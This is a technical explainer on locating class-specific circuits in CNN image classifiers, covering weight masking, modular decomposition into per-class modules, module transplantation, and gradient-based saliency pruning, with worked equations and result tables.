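Channel gates are used to find a circuit that is sufficient for a class, and they can rescale the channels they keep. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) instead masked each weight of a trained network with a 0 or 1, so that it was either removed or left unchanged. For CIFAR-10, they looked for the weights that one class needs and the other nine do not, rather than a sufficient circuit. If removing the weights found for cats ruins the network's ability to recognise them, part of the cat circuit is separate from the rest of the network. If it makes little difference, the network recognises cats mainly with features that it also needs for other classes.

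They chose to mask weights because they see channels and neurons as carrying values, while the weights do the calculation. On this view, two functions can share a channel without sharing weights.

### How a mask of zeros and ones can learn

Gradient descent needs quantities that change gradually, which a mask of zeros and ones does not. Csordás and colleagues therefore give each weight $w_i$ an adjustable number $l_i$, called its logit, and keep the weight with probability $\sigma(l_i)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. All logits start at about 2.20, which gives a probability of 0.9. At each training step, they draw two random numbers $U_1$ and $U_2$ between 0 and 1 for each weight and compute

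$$s_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{l_i - \ln(\ln U_1/\ln U_2)}{\tau}\right)$$

This is a Gumbel-sigmoid sample, named after the distribution of the random noise. The mask value $b_i$ is 1 if $s_i$ is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The network then runs with $w_i b_i$ in place of $w_i$.

The noise has this form so that $b_i$ equals 1 with probability exactly $\sigma(l_i)$. The condition $s_i > 0.5$ is equivalent to $U_1 > U_2^{e^{l_i}}$. At the starting value, $e^{l_i} = 9$, so the weight stays if $U_1 > U_2^9$. For a given $U_2$ this has probability $1 - U_2^9$, and the average over all values of $U_2$ is $1 - 1/10 = 0.9$. The temperature $\tau$ cancels out of the condition, and Csordás and colleagues set it to 1.

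The step from $s_i$ to $b_i$ is still a problem, because a function that jumps from 0 to 1 has a slope of zero everywhere else and would pass no gradient back to the logit. The straight-through estimator solves this by using $b_i$ when the network computes its output and the slope of $s_i$ when it computes gradients:

$$b_i = \big[\mathbf{1}[s_i > 0.5] - s_i\big]_{\text{stop}} + s_i$$

The subscript "stop" means that no gradient flows through the bracket. The two copies of $s_i$ cancel in the value of $b_i$, but only the last one contributes to the gradient.

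For example, a weight might be 0.5 at the start of mask training, with draws $U_1 = 0.3$ and $U_2 = 0.6$. The noise term is then 0.86, so $s = \sigma(2.20 - 0.86) = 0.79$ and $b = 1$, and the network uses the weight at its full value. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight actually used is −0.2, a larger weight would reduce the loss. The gradient with respect to the mask is then $-0.2 \times 0.5 = -0.1$. Multiplying this by the slope of the sigmoid, $0.79 \times 0.21$, gives a gradient of about −0.016 for the logit. Because this gradient is negative, gradient descent raises the logit, and the weight becomes more likely to stay.

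If the draws were 0.02 and 0.8 instead, the noise term would be 2.86, $s$ would be 0.34 and the network would run without the weight. The weight's logit would still receive a gradient, so a weight that is usually absent can come back. This gradient is approximate, but Csordás and colleagues point out that the errors cannot build up from layer to layer, because each path from the loss to a logit crosses only one approximated step.

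Nothing described so far removes a weight that is merely useless, so the loss also includes a penalty, $\alpha \sum_i l_i$, which pushes every logit down with the same constant gradient $\alpha$. In the smaller CIFAR-10 network, $\alpha$ is only about $8 \times 10^{-7}$. This is enough because the optimiser, Adam, divides each gradient by its typical recent size, so even a tiny gradient moves the logit by about 0.001 per step if it always points the same way. If a weight has no effect on the loss, its logit would fall from 2.20 to zero in roughly 2,200 of the 20,000 steps. If a weight clearly affects the loss, its logit receives much larger gradients from the images, and these determine whether the weight stays.

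After training, the final mask keeps each weight whose probability is above 0.5, or equivalently whose logit is positive. This rounding does little harm if nearly all probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Csordás and colleagues report that they generally are, but their published histograms come from arithmetic tasks, not CIFAR-10.

If $\alpha$ is too small, the mask keeps many unneeded weights and the classes seem to share more than they do, while if it is too large, the mask loses weights that the task requires. Their rule for choosing $\alpha$ is to train a mask on the full task, raise $\alpha$ until accuracy starts to fall, and then lower it until accuracy is acceptable again, for example above 95% of the original.

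### Ten masks with one class missing from each

The smaller network, which Csordás and colleagues call the simple CNN, has four convolutional layers with 32, 64, 128 and 256 channels. It averages each of the last 256 channels to one number, and a linear layer turns these numbers into ten class scores. The network has about 390,000 weights, three quarters of them in the fourth convolution. Csordás and colleagues trained it on all of CIFAR-10 and froze its weights. They then trained a control mask on all ten classes, to remove the weights that no class needs, and ten more masks, each on images of all classes but one. If a weight serves only to recognize cats, the penalty should remove it when the training images contain no cats.

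The output layer keeps the control mask in all ten cases, so any damage to a class has to come from the convolutional layers. Otherwise, a mask trained without cats could delete the 256 output-layer weights used only for the "cat" score. Accuracy on cats would then collapse without showing how the network detects them.

For each class, the table compares accuracy on that class under the control mask and under the mask trained without it, in percent, averaged over ten runs on validation images. The middle column lists the labels that the class's images receive more often under the second mask, with the increase in percentage points. Csordás and colleagues applied the same procedure to ResNet-110, a network with 110 layers.

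| Class left out | Simple CNN: control → left out | Labels that gain most | ResNet-110: control → left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 85 → 22 | bird +24, ship +19 | 92 → 1 |
| Automobile | 90 → 42 | truck +36 | 97 → 1 |
| Bird | 75 → 11 | airplane +14, deer +12 | 90 → 0 |
| Cat | 66 → 2 | dog +36 | 83 → 0 |
| Deer | 77 → 10 | bird +19, horse +19 | 91 → 1 |
| Dog | 70 → 7 | cat +43 | 88 → 0 |
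| Frog | 86 → 19 | cat +23, bird +21 | 94 → 0 |
| Horse | 85 → 38 | deer +22 | 94 → 1 |
| Ship | 90 → 38 | airplane +31 | 94 → 0 |
| Truck | 88 → 31 | automobile +40 | 96 → 1 |

Csordás and colleagues describe the fall in accuracy in the simple CNN as 40 to 60%. It is slightly larger in their per-class results, at 47 to 67 percentage points, with an average of 59. The cat class loses almost all of its accuracy, while the automobile and horse classes keep nearly half of theirs. In ResNet-110, no class keeps more than 1%.

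Accuracy on the other nine classes barely falls. In the simple CNN, average accuracy drops for only one of the 90 pairs of missing and remaining classes, with deer losing one point when automobiles are missing. It often rises. Leaving out cats raises accuracy on dogs by 11 points, and leaving out dogs raises accuracy on cats by the same amount. In ResNet-110, the largest average fall in a remaining class is 2 points. If we apply the specificity formula from the first section, with the control mask in place of the full model, the weights lost when cats are missing score about 66 points, because accuracy falls by 64 points on cats and rises by an average of 2 on the other classes.

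These effects are large, which is surprising in convolutional networks, where one would expect cats and dogs to share most of their features. But the weights the mask removes as "exclusive" to one class are those the other nine don't need, and these include some that they use. For example, if a weight adds a lot of evidence for "cat" and a little for "dog", and the network can recognise dogs without it, the penalty may remove it, and the experiment then counts it as belonging to cats alone. The falls are therefore better read as an upper limit on how much of each class's circuit is separate.

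Network size also matters. Csordás and colleagues note that networks with too little capacity for their task share more weights, and on an arithmetic task the amount of sharing changed with network size even when all sizes could solve it. ResNet-110 classifies CIFAR-10 much better than the simple CNN and probably has capacity to spare, which may partly explain why its falls in accuracy are close to total.

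Dropout also seems to make the network rely more on weights that serve one class. The simple CNN uses dropout in its last two convolutional layers. Without it, the average fall is 38 points instead of 59, although the network's overall accuracy is only 3 or 4 points lower. Lange reports in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* that dropout also greatly increased modularity as measured by groups of units, so the result is less likely to be an artifact of weight masks.

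### What the confused labels add

When the mask is trained without airplanes, the network labels many airplanes "bird" or "ship". Csordás and colleagues suggest that it falls back on the blue background these classes share. They similarly attribute the confusion between trucks and automobiles to shared tyres, shape and roads. These explanations are plausible, but nobody tested them, for instance by changing the background of the airplanes.

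The same pattern could also have a simpler explanation. Even under the control mask, the network most often mislabels airplanes as "ship" (4% of all airplanes) or "bird" (3%). If an experimenter kept every weight and only forbade the answer "airplane", each airplane would receive its second-best label, and many of these would presumably be "ship" or "bird" too. This comparison would take very little work. Without it, the confusions show which classes look alike to the network but not which weights they share. Csordás and colleagues come close to this view. They find similar confusions in ResNet-110 and in the simple CNN with and without dropout, and conclude that the pattern comes mostly from the data and not from the architecture.

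### Can a mask build the function it is meant to find?

*Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) showed that a mask can make a network with untrained weights classify images. This is a strong reason to doubt, in general, the assumption behind everything above that a mask uncovers something the trained network already did.

They first used a simple rule to choose which weights to keep. They trained a network in the ordinary way and picked the weights that ended up large and with the same sign as at the start. They then returned those weights to their random starting values and set the rest to zero. A network with random weights gets about 10% of MNIST digits right, but with this mask it got about 80%. The mask still contained information from training, because the rule depends on the trained weights.

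They then trained the masks directly on frozen random weights. The method is very close to the one for CIFAR-10 above, and the main difference is that it has no penalty. Each weight has a number that a sigmoid turns into the probability of keeping that weight, and a random draw at each step decides whether it stays. A further version makes up for the missing weights by multiplying those left in each layer by the layer's total number of weights divided by the number kept. The table gives the best test accuracy in percent. The MNIST network is fully connected, and the others have two, four and six convolutional layers.

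| Network | Mask from the simple rule | Learned mask | Learned mask with rescaling | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 79.3 | 95.3 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10, two layers | 22.3 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| CIFAR-10, four layers | 23.7 | 65.4 | 71.7 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR-10, six layers | 24.0 | 65.3 | 76.3 | 78.3 |

On MNIST, choosing which random weights to keep works as well as training them. On CIFAR-10, the six-layer network's accuracy comes within 2 percentage points of training if the weights can be rescaled. Before masking, the random network could not recognise digits or cats, so there was no circuit to find, and masking must have created one. Zhou and colleagues call masking a form of training.

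Csordás and colleagues give three reasons why this may not apply to their masks. First, their networks are already trained, so the weights fit together in a particular way and are less likely to contain a very different function. Second, the masks are trained on part of the network's training data, so the easiest way to reach a low loss is to keep what already works. Third, masks on random weights do worse on harder tasks.

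The second reason is the best of the three, because the network already solves the task when mask training starts, and large changes would usually make it worse. The third is weaker than it sounds, because the gap on CIFAR-10, the dataset in question, shrinks to 2 points with rescaling. Csordás and colleagues don't rescale, which helps their case somewhat, since the gap in the six-layer network is 13 points without rescaling. The first reason also has limits. *Piggyback* (Mallya, 2018) trains binary masks on a frozen network that has already learned one task, so that it performs a new one. The trained network may already have had features that suited the new task, but the mask still turned them into a function the network did not perform before.

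### Masking only half of the layers

Csordás and colleagues also tested the objection directly. After training a mask, they applied it to only roughly half of the network, masking the early layers in one version and the late layers in the other. A mask that builds a new function will probably change what the layers pass to each other, so the unmasked layers would receive values they cannot use and accuracy would collapse. If the mask has only removed unneeded weights, the two halves should still work together.

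Csordás and colleagues ran this test on several networks, including the simple CNN on CIFAR-10, and nearly all of them lost little accuracy. The exception was a large fully connected network that adds two separate pairs of numbers. It did badly when only its early layers were masked, though still far better than chance. They suspect that this network has several parallel routes to the answer and that the mask cuts some of them off halfway, leaving the unmasked later layers with incomplete input. A smaller network trained on the same task did not have the problem, which fits this explanation.

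The test makes it unlikely that the CIFAR-10 mask reorganised the network completely, but it cannot rule out smaller changes. A later layer may still work when its input shifts moderately, and such shifts could change how the network handles a particular class. Csordás and colleagues also don't specify whether the CIFAR-10 mask in this test was trained on all ten classes or on nine.

The experimenters used the same arithmetic task to check that the method can detect shared weights. In an ordinary trained network, the masks for the two additions overlapped little, even though the operation is identical. The experimenters then copied the input and output weights of one pair of numbers to the other, so that the two pairs were indistinguishable to the hidden layers. After this change, the masks overlapped almost perfectly in the hidden layers, as expected.

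In the same task, the experimenters deleted all the hidden weights that a mask had selected for one addition but left the input and output layers complete. The network still got about 90% of those additions right, so it contained at least one other circuit for the same job that the mask had missed. If image classifiers have similar duplicates, a mask for nine classes may keep one circuit and drop another that the full model also used.

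### Do repeated searches find the same mask?

Random draws influence every step of mask training, so a second run could produce a different mask. To test this, Csordás and colleagues trained ten copies of the simple CNN without dropout. For each copy, they picked ten random pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and trained two separate masks for every pair. The two masks had an average IoU of 93.26%, with a standard deviation of 0.96 percentage points over the 100 comparisons.

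An IoU of 93% is far above chance unless the masks keep nearly all the weights. By the formula in the first section, two random masks would each need to keep about 96.5% of the weights to reach it, and masks for only two classes should be much smaller. Differences between layers could raise the chance level, but hardly by enough to explain 93%.

The figure does not apply directly to the masks in the table of CIFAR-10 results, which were trained on nine classes and, in the main version, on a network with dropout. Csordás and colleagues tested pairs of classes because smaller masks are likely to be less stable, which makes the test harder. But testing a network without dropout makes it easier, because they expect dropout to create interchangeable groups of weights, and repeated searches would then pick different groups. It would also help to know the overlap between masks for different pairs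 of classes in the same network.

Stability also does not resolve the objection from random networks. Both masks start from the same logits and minimise the same loss on the same frozen weights, so the search could well produce the same function twice even if it were building a new one.

### The mask may push the missing class out

Another problem is specific to leaving out a class. Csordás and colleagues do not discuss it, and what follows is an inference from their loss and their published results. They assume that a mask trained without cats ignores cats, so that cat weights disappear only because nothing needs them. But the loss still includes the "cat" score. For cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score $z_k$ is

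$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where $p_k$ is the network's probability for label $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the true label and 0 for the others. If there are no cats among the images, $y_{\text{cat}}$ is always 0, and the gradient for the "cat" score is $p_{\text{cat}}$, which is always positive. Every image therefore pushes the "cat" score down. In normal training the images of cats push it back up, but here there are none.

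Suppose a photograph of a dog gets a "dog" score of 3, a "cat" score of 2, and very low scores for all other classes. The probability of "cat" is 0.27 and the cross-entropy is 0.31. If the mask removes a weight that contributed 1 to the "cat" score, the probability of "cat" falls to 0.12 and the cross-entropy to 0.13, so removing the weight lowers the loss even without a penalty. Yet the weight did affect the output on images of dogs, and the network may need it to recognise cats. Training the mask tends to remove weights that raise the "cat" score and keep weights that lower it. Keeping the output layer fixed does not prevent this, since the earlier layers still determine the 256 numbers it receives.

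The published results fit this account well. Under the control mask, the simple CNN labels 14% of dogs and 4% of birds, deer and frogs as cats. Under the mask trained without cats, these rates are all about zero. Likewise, when any of the other nine classes is left out, images of the remaining classes almost never receive its label. This explains why the remaining classes often do better, and why dogs gain most when cats are missing.

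However, a network that had lost its cat detectors might also stop calling dogs cats, so this pattern alone can't settle the question. The automobile results are slightly more informative. When automobiles are left out of mask training, the simple CNN still labels 42% of them correctly, while the share of trucks it labels "automobile" falls from 6% to about zero, so it can evidently still tell many cars from trucks. The "automobile" score seems to have dropped for all images, so that only the clearest cars still get the label, although a partial loss of car features could have a similar effect.

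If anything, the ResNet-110 results suggest the opposite. A network of this size probably gives almost no probability to wrong labels on its training images, which would leave little incentive to push a score down, yet its scores fall the most. But mask training begins by dropping about a tenth of the weights at random, which may cause enough mistakes to restore that incentive.

Two changes to the experiment would distinguish between the explanations. The first would leave the missing class out of the softmax too, so that the network chooses among nine labels during mask training. Training on the images would then no longer push the "cat" score down, and only the penalty could remove weights used only for cats. If accuracy on cats still collapsed when the tenth label was restored, the original interpretation would have much stronger support. The second would keep all ten labels in the softmax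 but set the penalty to zero. Idle weights would then mostly stay, so a collapse would have to come from training that lowers the "cat" score.

Training with nine labels does not fix the level of the "cat" score, so it may drift up or down for all images alike. A fair test should therefore measure how well the score separates cats from other images, as well as how often "cat" wins. One could subtract the highest other score from the "cat" score and measure how often the difference is larger for a random cat than for a random image of another class. Adding a constant to every "cat" score does not change this measure. One could also apply it to the masks that Csordás and colleagues have already trained. If it stays nearly as high as under the control mask, the network has kept most of what it needs to recognise cats, and the fall from 66% to 2% mainly reflects a lower "cat" score.

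## Splitting a classifier into one module per class

The masks of Csordás and colleagues delete the weights that nine classes don't need, but they don't produce a standalone cat recogniser. Software engineers have tried to build standalone recognisers so that they can repair a trained classifier like a program, by replacing one faulty component and leaving the rest alone. They cut a ten-class network into ten modules, each of which takes an image and outputs whether it belongs to one class. A module is a class circuit with a yes-or-no output. Unlike most class circuits, modules are also tested on whether all ten together classify as well as the original network, and whether a single module still works alongside a different network.

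### Cutting out a digit

In *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2020) started with small fully connected networks that had one to four hidden layers of 49 neurons each. They trained four of these networks on MNIST and four on each of three other datasets in the same format, which show clothing, Japanese characters and the letters A to J.

To build the module for "5", they run 1,000 training images of a 5 through the network. When a hidden neuron is inactive on an image, they set its connections to zero, so that the module keeps mainly the connections that all the 5s share. They stop once fewer than 10% of the weights into the output layer are left. At this point the module outputs "5" for every image, like the constant "cat" circuit in the first section. They then run images of the other nine digits and restore the connections of neurons that are active on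 them. Finally, they merge the nine other output neurons into one "not 5" neuron, whose incoming weights are the average of the nine neurons' weights.

The order of these steps matters. In one variant, Pan and Rajan used the other digits first and the module's own digit last. In 14 of the 16 networks, the modules hardly overlapped, with an average IoU of 0.14 or less, but their combined accuracy was below 24%, and often no better than guessing. In the other two networks, the modules overlapped by about half, and their combined accuracy was 96% and 84%. The modules that could reject other labels were thus the ones that shared many connections, which makes sense if rejecting a 3 requires some of the evidence for a 3.

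### From ten modules back to one classifier

To classify an image, Pan and Rajan run all ten modules. If exactly one outputs "yes", they use its label. If several or none do, they use the label of the module that gives its own label the highest probability.

This rule has a consequence that affects how to read the results. In a module from which nothing has been removed, the score for "not $k$" is the average of the other nine scores. The margin in favour of label $k$ is then

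$$z_k - \frac{1}{9}\sum_{j\neq k} z_j = \frac{10\,z_k - S}{9}, \qquad S = \sum_{j=1}^{10} z_j$$

Since $S$ is the same for all ten modules, the module with the largest margin is the one whose label had the highest score in the full model. Ten complete copies of the network would therefore reproduce its labels exactly, so high combined accuracy is not very informative unless the modules are also small.

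Recombination lowered accuracy by an average of 0.01 percentage points over the 16 networks. Without one network for letters, which gained 3.45 points, the average loss would be 0.24. The largest loss on MNIST was from 98.47% to 96.33%. These losses are small, but the cuts were also small. In the nine networks that lost no accuracy, only about a third of the connections were inactive.

### Modules for CIFAR-10

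In a convolutional layer, the same filter weights serve every position in the image, so cutting one neuron's connections also affects the others. Pan and Rajan (2021), in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, therefore leave the weights unchanged. For each class, they find the positions in each channel where the value is never positive on that class's training images, and set those positions to zero in the class's module. As before, they then use images of the other classes to restore some of what they removed.

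Qi, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Patching Weak Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition*, remove whole channels instead. Their plain network has 13 convolutional layers and 4,224 channels, which gives $2^{4224}$ possible modules per class. To reduce this number, they rank the channels by their activation on the class and put similarly ranked ones into groups of about ten. Their method, CNNSplitter, then runs a genetic algorithm that starts with 100 candidate modules per class. In each generation, it keeps the best 50, creates new candidates by swapping parts between pairs, and switches each group on or off with a probability of 0.1. It runs for up to 200 generations.

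The algorithm judges a candidate by the best ten-module classifier that it takes part in:

$$\text{fitness} = 0.9 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.1 \times \text{average}(1 - \text{IoU})$$

The second term rewards modules for differing from each other. The combined classifier takes each class's score from that class's module, such as the "cat" score from the cat module, and predicts the class with the highest score.

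A successor, GradSplitter, replaces the genetic algorithm with learned masks over channels. In *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition*, Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023) train all ten masks together on the true labels, with a penalty on the share of channels kept. They warn that a masked network may give its own label the highest score on every image. To prevent this, they add a two-layer head with 11 neurons to each module, which turns the masked network's ten scores into one probability. The head's weights are new, so the module is no longer purely a part of the original network. The head can also lower the probability of "cat" when the "dog" score is high, so a cat module may still depend on evidence about dogs.

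The table compares the three methods on CIFAR-10. For the first method, the last column is the IoU between a module and the full model, which equals the share of the model kept if the module is a subset of it. For the other two, it is the share of channels kept.

| Method | Network | Full model | Ten modules combined | Average module size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive positions removed | ResNet-20 | 87.1% | 87.0% | 75% |
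| Inactive positions removed | ResNet-32 | 85.3% | 78.6% | 51% |
| Inactive positions removed | ResNet-56 | 86.7% | 84.5% | 41% |
| CNNSplitter | Plain | 89.8% | 86.1% | 62% |
| CNNSplitter | Residual | 90.4% | 85.6% | 58% |
| GradSplitter | Plain | 89.8% | 88.9% | 41% |
| GradSplitter | Residual | 90.4% | 89.1% | 41% |

The ResNet-20 result looks the best, but its modules keep three quarters of the network. GradSplitter's results are more impressive because it removes well over half of the channels and loses only about one point of accuracy. Its modules keep more channels in the early layers and fewer in the late ones than CNNSplitter's do, which Qi and colleagues attribute to early layers detecting general features. Training on true labels also helps, but makes it less certain that a module recognises cats the way the full model did.

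None of this shows that the modules are separate from each other. CNNSplitter's modules have an average IoU of 0.47 in the plain network and 0.44 in the residual one. By the formula in the first section, random modules of the same sizes would have an IoU of about 0.45 and 0.41. Qi and colleagues take the measured values as a sign that the modules differ. The modules do differ, but only about as much as random ones would, even though the search rewarded them for being different.

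### Moving a module into another network

If a module contains what is needed to recognise its class, a module from a strong network should be able to correct a weak one. Pan and Rajan tested this on their small networks by replacing modules in a one-layer network, one at a time, with the module for the same label from a four-layer network. Accuracy improved in only 10 of 40 cases and fell by 0.76 points on average. On MNIST, eight of the ten replacements reduced accuracy, even though the four-layer network was more accurate than the one-layer network (96.8% against 94.9%).

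Pan and Rajan got a better result with a network that had a specific fault: they had trained it on only 500 images of the digit 5, but 6,000 of every other digit. Its accuracy rose from 96.82% to 98.66% after they split it into modules and replaced the one for "5". The gain equals 184 of the 10,000 test images. If it came entirely from 5s, it would be roughly a fifth of all the 5s in the test set. Accuracy on each digit would show whether it did.

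On CIFAR-10, Pan and Rajan replaced single modules from ResNet-32 with modules from the more accurate ResNet-20. Replacing the module for any one of the ten classes raised accuracy from 78.6% to between 79.2% and 80.9%. However, ResNet-32 was 85.3% accurate before it was split, so the replacements recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

Qi and colleagues ran a larger and more demanding experiment, in which the two networks share only one class. Each weak network for the CIFAR test recognises one CIFAR-10 class, such as cats, and nine CIFAR-100 classes that the donor has never trained on: apple, baby, bed, bicycle, bottle, bridge, camel, clock and rose. Some weak networks have too few layers, some stopped training too early (underfitting), and some trained without the usual protections against memorising the training images (overfitting). Ten target classes, three kinds of weakness and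 two architectures make 60 such networks. Another 30 classify photographs of house numbers.

To correct the "cat" label, the experimenters run the weak network and the donor's cat module on the same image. They convert the weak network's scores to probabilities with softmax. They rescale the module's "cat" score $o$ to

$$o' = \frac{o - o_{\min}}{o_{\max} - o_{\min}}$$

where the minimum and maximum come from training images of cats. They then replace the weak network's probability for "cat" with $o'$, and the highest of the ten values decides the label. The rescaling is necessary because scores from two separately trained networks can have very different ranges.

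The table gives precision and recall on the target class, in percent, averaged over the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Recall is the share of target images that receive the right label.

| Weak network | Precision: before | CNNSplitter | GradSplitter | Recall: before | CNNSplitter | GradSplitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, too few layers | 73.3 | 82.8 | 90.1 | 74.5 | 70.2 | 73.6 |
| Plain, underfitting | 49.4 | 70.9 | 76.8 | 36.9 | 65.0 | 78.1 |
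| Plain, overfitting | 57.3 | 71.6 | 88.4 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 61.5 |
| Residual, too few layers | 78.1 | 90.0 | 90.8 | 74.3 | 68.7 | 69.9 |
| Residual, underfitting | 45.6 | 81.7 | 83.2 | 39.0 | 53.6 | 57.3 |
| Residual, overfitting | 57.5 | 76.1 | 75.9 | 57.9 | 55.8 | 55.1 |

Precision rises in every row, but recall falls in four of the six with CNNSplitter's modules. Simply halving the weak network's "cat" probability could produce the same pattern, because the network would label fewer images "cat", probably with higher precision and certainly with no higher recall. There is much stronger evidence that the modules do more than rescale probabilities in the underfitting networks, where precision and recall both rise by a lot. One of these networks recognised only 3% of cats, and CNNSplitter's module raised this to 53%, while precision fell from 60% to 56%. Rescaling also doesn't easily explain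 GradSplitter's results for the plain networks. In those with too few layers, for example, precision rises by 17 points and recall falls by only 1.

Qi and colleagues also report that CNNSplitter's modules improved accuracy on the other classes in 85 of the 90 networks, by 1.18 points on average. This is less informative than it sounds, because the procedure changes only the target class's score. If the target is "cat", the new module can affect whether a camel image is labeled correctly only by changing whether the "cat" score beats the "camel" score. A module that always output zero for "cat" would give the highest possible accuracy on the other nine classes.

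The successful cases show that a module is self-contained. It computes a usable score from the pixels without the channels that the search removed, and the score remains useful when the competing labels are ones the donor network never learned. The score isn't guaranteed to remain useful in that setting. When Pan and Rajan combined ten digit modules with modules for the letters A and B from another network, accuracy was 83.40%, against 91.45% for a network trained on all twelve labels.

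The experiment doesn't show how much of the result depends on the module in particular. Qi and colleagues don't compare it with the complete donor, whose "cat" score they could have transferred in the same way. If the complete donor did equally well, the result would show that the donor recognises cats and can do so without many of its channels, but not that cats have a circuit of their own. The cat and dog modules may share most of their channels and still both transfer well. It would also be useful to compare the module with the same number of channels chosen at random from each layer. The test is also lenient in one respect, because a cat module doesn't have to distinguish cats from dogs when the weak network's other classes are apples, beds and clocks.

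A transplant also doesn't show that the two networks recognise cats in a similar way. The module and the weak network run side by side and are combined only at the output, so a transplant can work whether or not their internal parts correspond.

Qi and colleagues extended the idea by building a whole classifier from transplanted modules. They trained ten plain networks on different, uneven samples of CIFAR-10, split each into modules with GradSplitter, and chose the best module for every label. The assembled classifier reached 86.26% accuracy, compared with 81.01% for the best single network, and two other architectures gained about 4 points. The choice of module clearly matters, since F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) for the dog modules ranged from 35% to 77%. But averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks usually improves accuracy too, so the gain may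 come partly from pooling ten networks and their training data. An ensemble of the complete networks would be the natural comparison.

### Training that separates the classes from the start

Another approach is to train the network so that it is easier to split into modules. *Modularizing while Training* (2023) describes a method that identifies the weights the network needs for each training image. Training then optimizes for accuracy while also encouraging the network to use the same weights for images of the same class (cohesion) and different weights for images of different classes (low coupling). After training, each module keeps only the weights responsible for its class.

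*PICNN* (2023) assigns filters to classes by learning a matrix with an entry for every pair of filter and class, which records how the two correspond. An earlier method, Class-Specific Gate, uses a matrix of zeros and ones for the same purpose. With such a matrix, a researcher can read off which filters correspond to the cat class without searching for them afterwards.

However, modules with less overlap do not necessarily work. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) reports that modules from one earlier method lost over 40% in accuracy when recombined, despite sharing fewer weights in the convolutional layers. This resembles the MNIST variant whose modules overlapped very little but barely worked. The paper proposes a training method, MODA, whose modules it describes as preserving accuracy.

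Networks trained with a penalty on shared weights are poor evidence about ordinary ones, even if they lose no accuracy. Ordinary training rewards only the right label. If a fur detector helps with both cats and dogs, nothing discourages the network from using it for both, and sharing is especially useful in a small network. The penalty may lead the network to learn two fur detectors, or to rely on other evidence for one of the animals. A separate cat circuit in that network shows that separation is possible, but the circuit is a product of the penalty. Much milder changes to training also affect the result, as dropout did in the experiments of Csordás and colleagues.

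Networks with assigned filters could still be used to test methods for finding circuits in ordinary networks, because the correct answer is known. If a mask search or a genetic algorithm fails to find the filters assigned to cats during training, its results on ordinary networks deserve less trust.

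## Scoring connections by gradient for a single output

Saliency pruning scores every weight, kernel or channel by estimating how much one chosen output, such as the "cat" score, would change without it. The experimenter keeps the highest-scoring parts and sets the rest to zero. This is much faster than learning a mask, which takes thousands of training steps per class, or running a genetic search, which has to test thousands of candidate modules.

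### Estimating the effect of a removal

Measuring a weight's effect exactly requires setting it to zero and running the network again, which means a million extra runs for a network with a million weights. *SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) avoids this by multiplying each weight by a switch that is 1 when the weight is present and 0 when it is absent. It then uses the rate at which the loss changes with respect to each switch, measured at 1. This rate equals the weight times its gradient, and one forward and one backward pass are enough to compute it for every weight.

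Lee and colleagues wanted to shrink networks before training, so they scored the effect on the loss. Hamblin and colleagues put a single output $f$ in its place:

$$f(w_j = 0) \approx f(w_j) - w_j\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_j}, \qquad S_j = \left|\,w_j\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_j}\right|$$

The estimate treats $f$ as linear in $w_j$. In a simple ReLU network, the estimate is exact as long as removing the weight doesn't switch any neuron on or off.

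Suppose the "cat" score is $z = \text{ReLU}(2w_1 + 4w_2) + 5w_3$, with $w_1 = 1.5$, $w_2 = -0.5$ and $w_3 = 0.3$. The ReLU's input is $3 - 2 = 1$, so $z = 1 + 1.5 = 2.5$.

| Weight | Value | Gradient | Estimated change in $z$ if removed | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 1.5 | 2 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| $w_2$ | −0.5 | 4 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| $w_3$ | 0.3 | 5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The estimate ranks $w_1$ first, although $w_1$ has the smallest effect. Removing it lowers the neuron's input by 3, but the neuron's output can only fall from 1 to 0. If we keep the top two weights by estimate, the score is 1.0. Keeping $w_2$ and $w_3$ instead gives 1.5, which is closer to the original 2.5.

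Scoring each connection by actually removing it would fix the ranking, but the circuit could still include $w_2$ unnecessarily. Without $w_1$, the neuron is off whether or not $w_2$ is there, so $w_3$ alone also gives 1.5. In the full network, $w_2$ matters only because it offsets $w_1$. Any method that scores parts one at a time in the full network can therefore keep parts that do nothing in the circuit.

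In real networks the estimate is often good. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov et al., 2019) compared it with exact removal by pruning filters and neurons, without retraining, from a small CIFAR-10 network with 73% accuracy. Choosing each removal by exact testing kept the loss lowest, and the first-order estimate kept it nearly as low. On larger ImageNet networks, the rank correlation between the paper's estimates and a reliable measure of true importance was above 93%.

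These results concern the loss over all classes, so they don't guarantee an equally good ranking for one label. By the end of training, the average gradient of the loss is close to zero. Molchanov and colleagues found that this ruined the estimate for large groups of weights when they added up the contributions before squaring them. The gradient of a "cat" score need not be close to zero, so scoring for a single output may avoid this problem.

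### Circuits for a single feature

Hamblin and colleagues compared three ways to score a kernel. The SNIP rule averages $S_j$ over the kernel's weights. ActGrad multiplies each value the kernel outputs by its gradient, takes the absolute value and averages over all positions. FORCE applies the SNIP rule ten times and removes more kernels each time, so later scores are computed on a network that has already lost many parts. If $w_1$ in the example were removed first, $w_2$ would score zero in the next round.

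Hamblin and colleagues tested the rules on 60 filters in each of five ImageNet networks, using 2,000 images for scoring and circuits that kept between 0.1% and 99% of the kernels. All three rules preserved the filters' activations better than keeping the largest weights did. The rules performed similarly, though ActGrad was slightly better in places. It is a bit surprising that FORCE brought no gain, given the interactions it should handle. They point out that each round approximates the previous pruned network, not the original, so errors can accumulate. Repeated scoring also led the deliberately flawed search of Khakzar and colleagues to include silent neurons.

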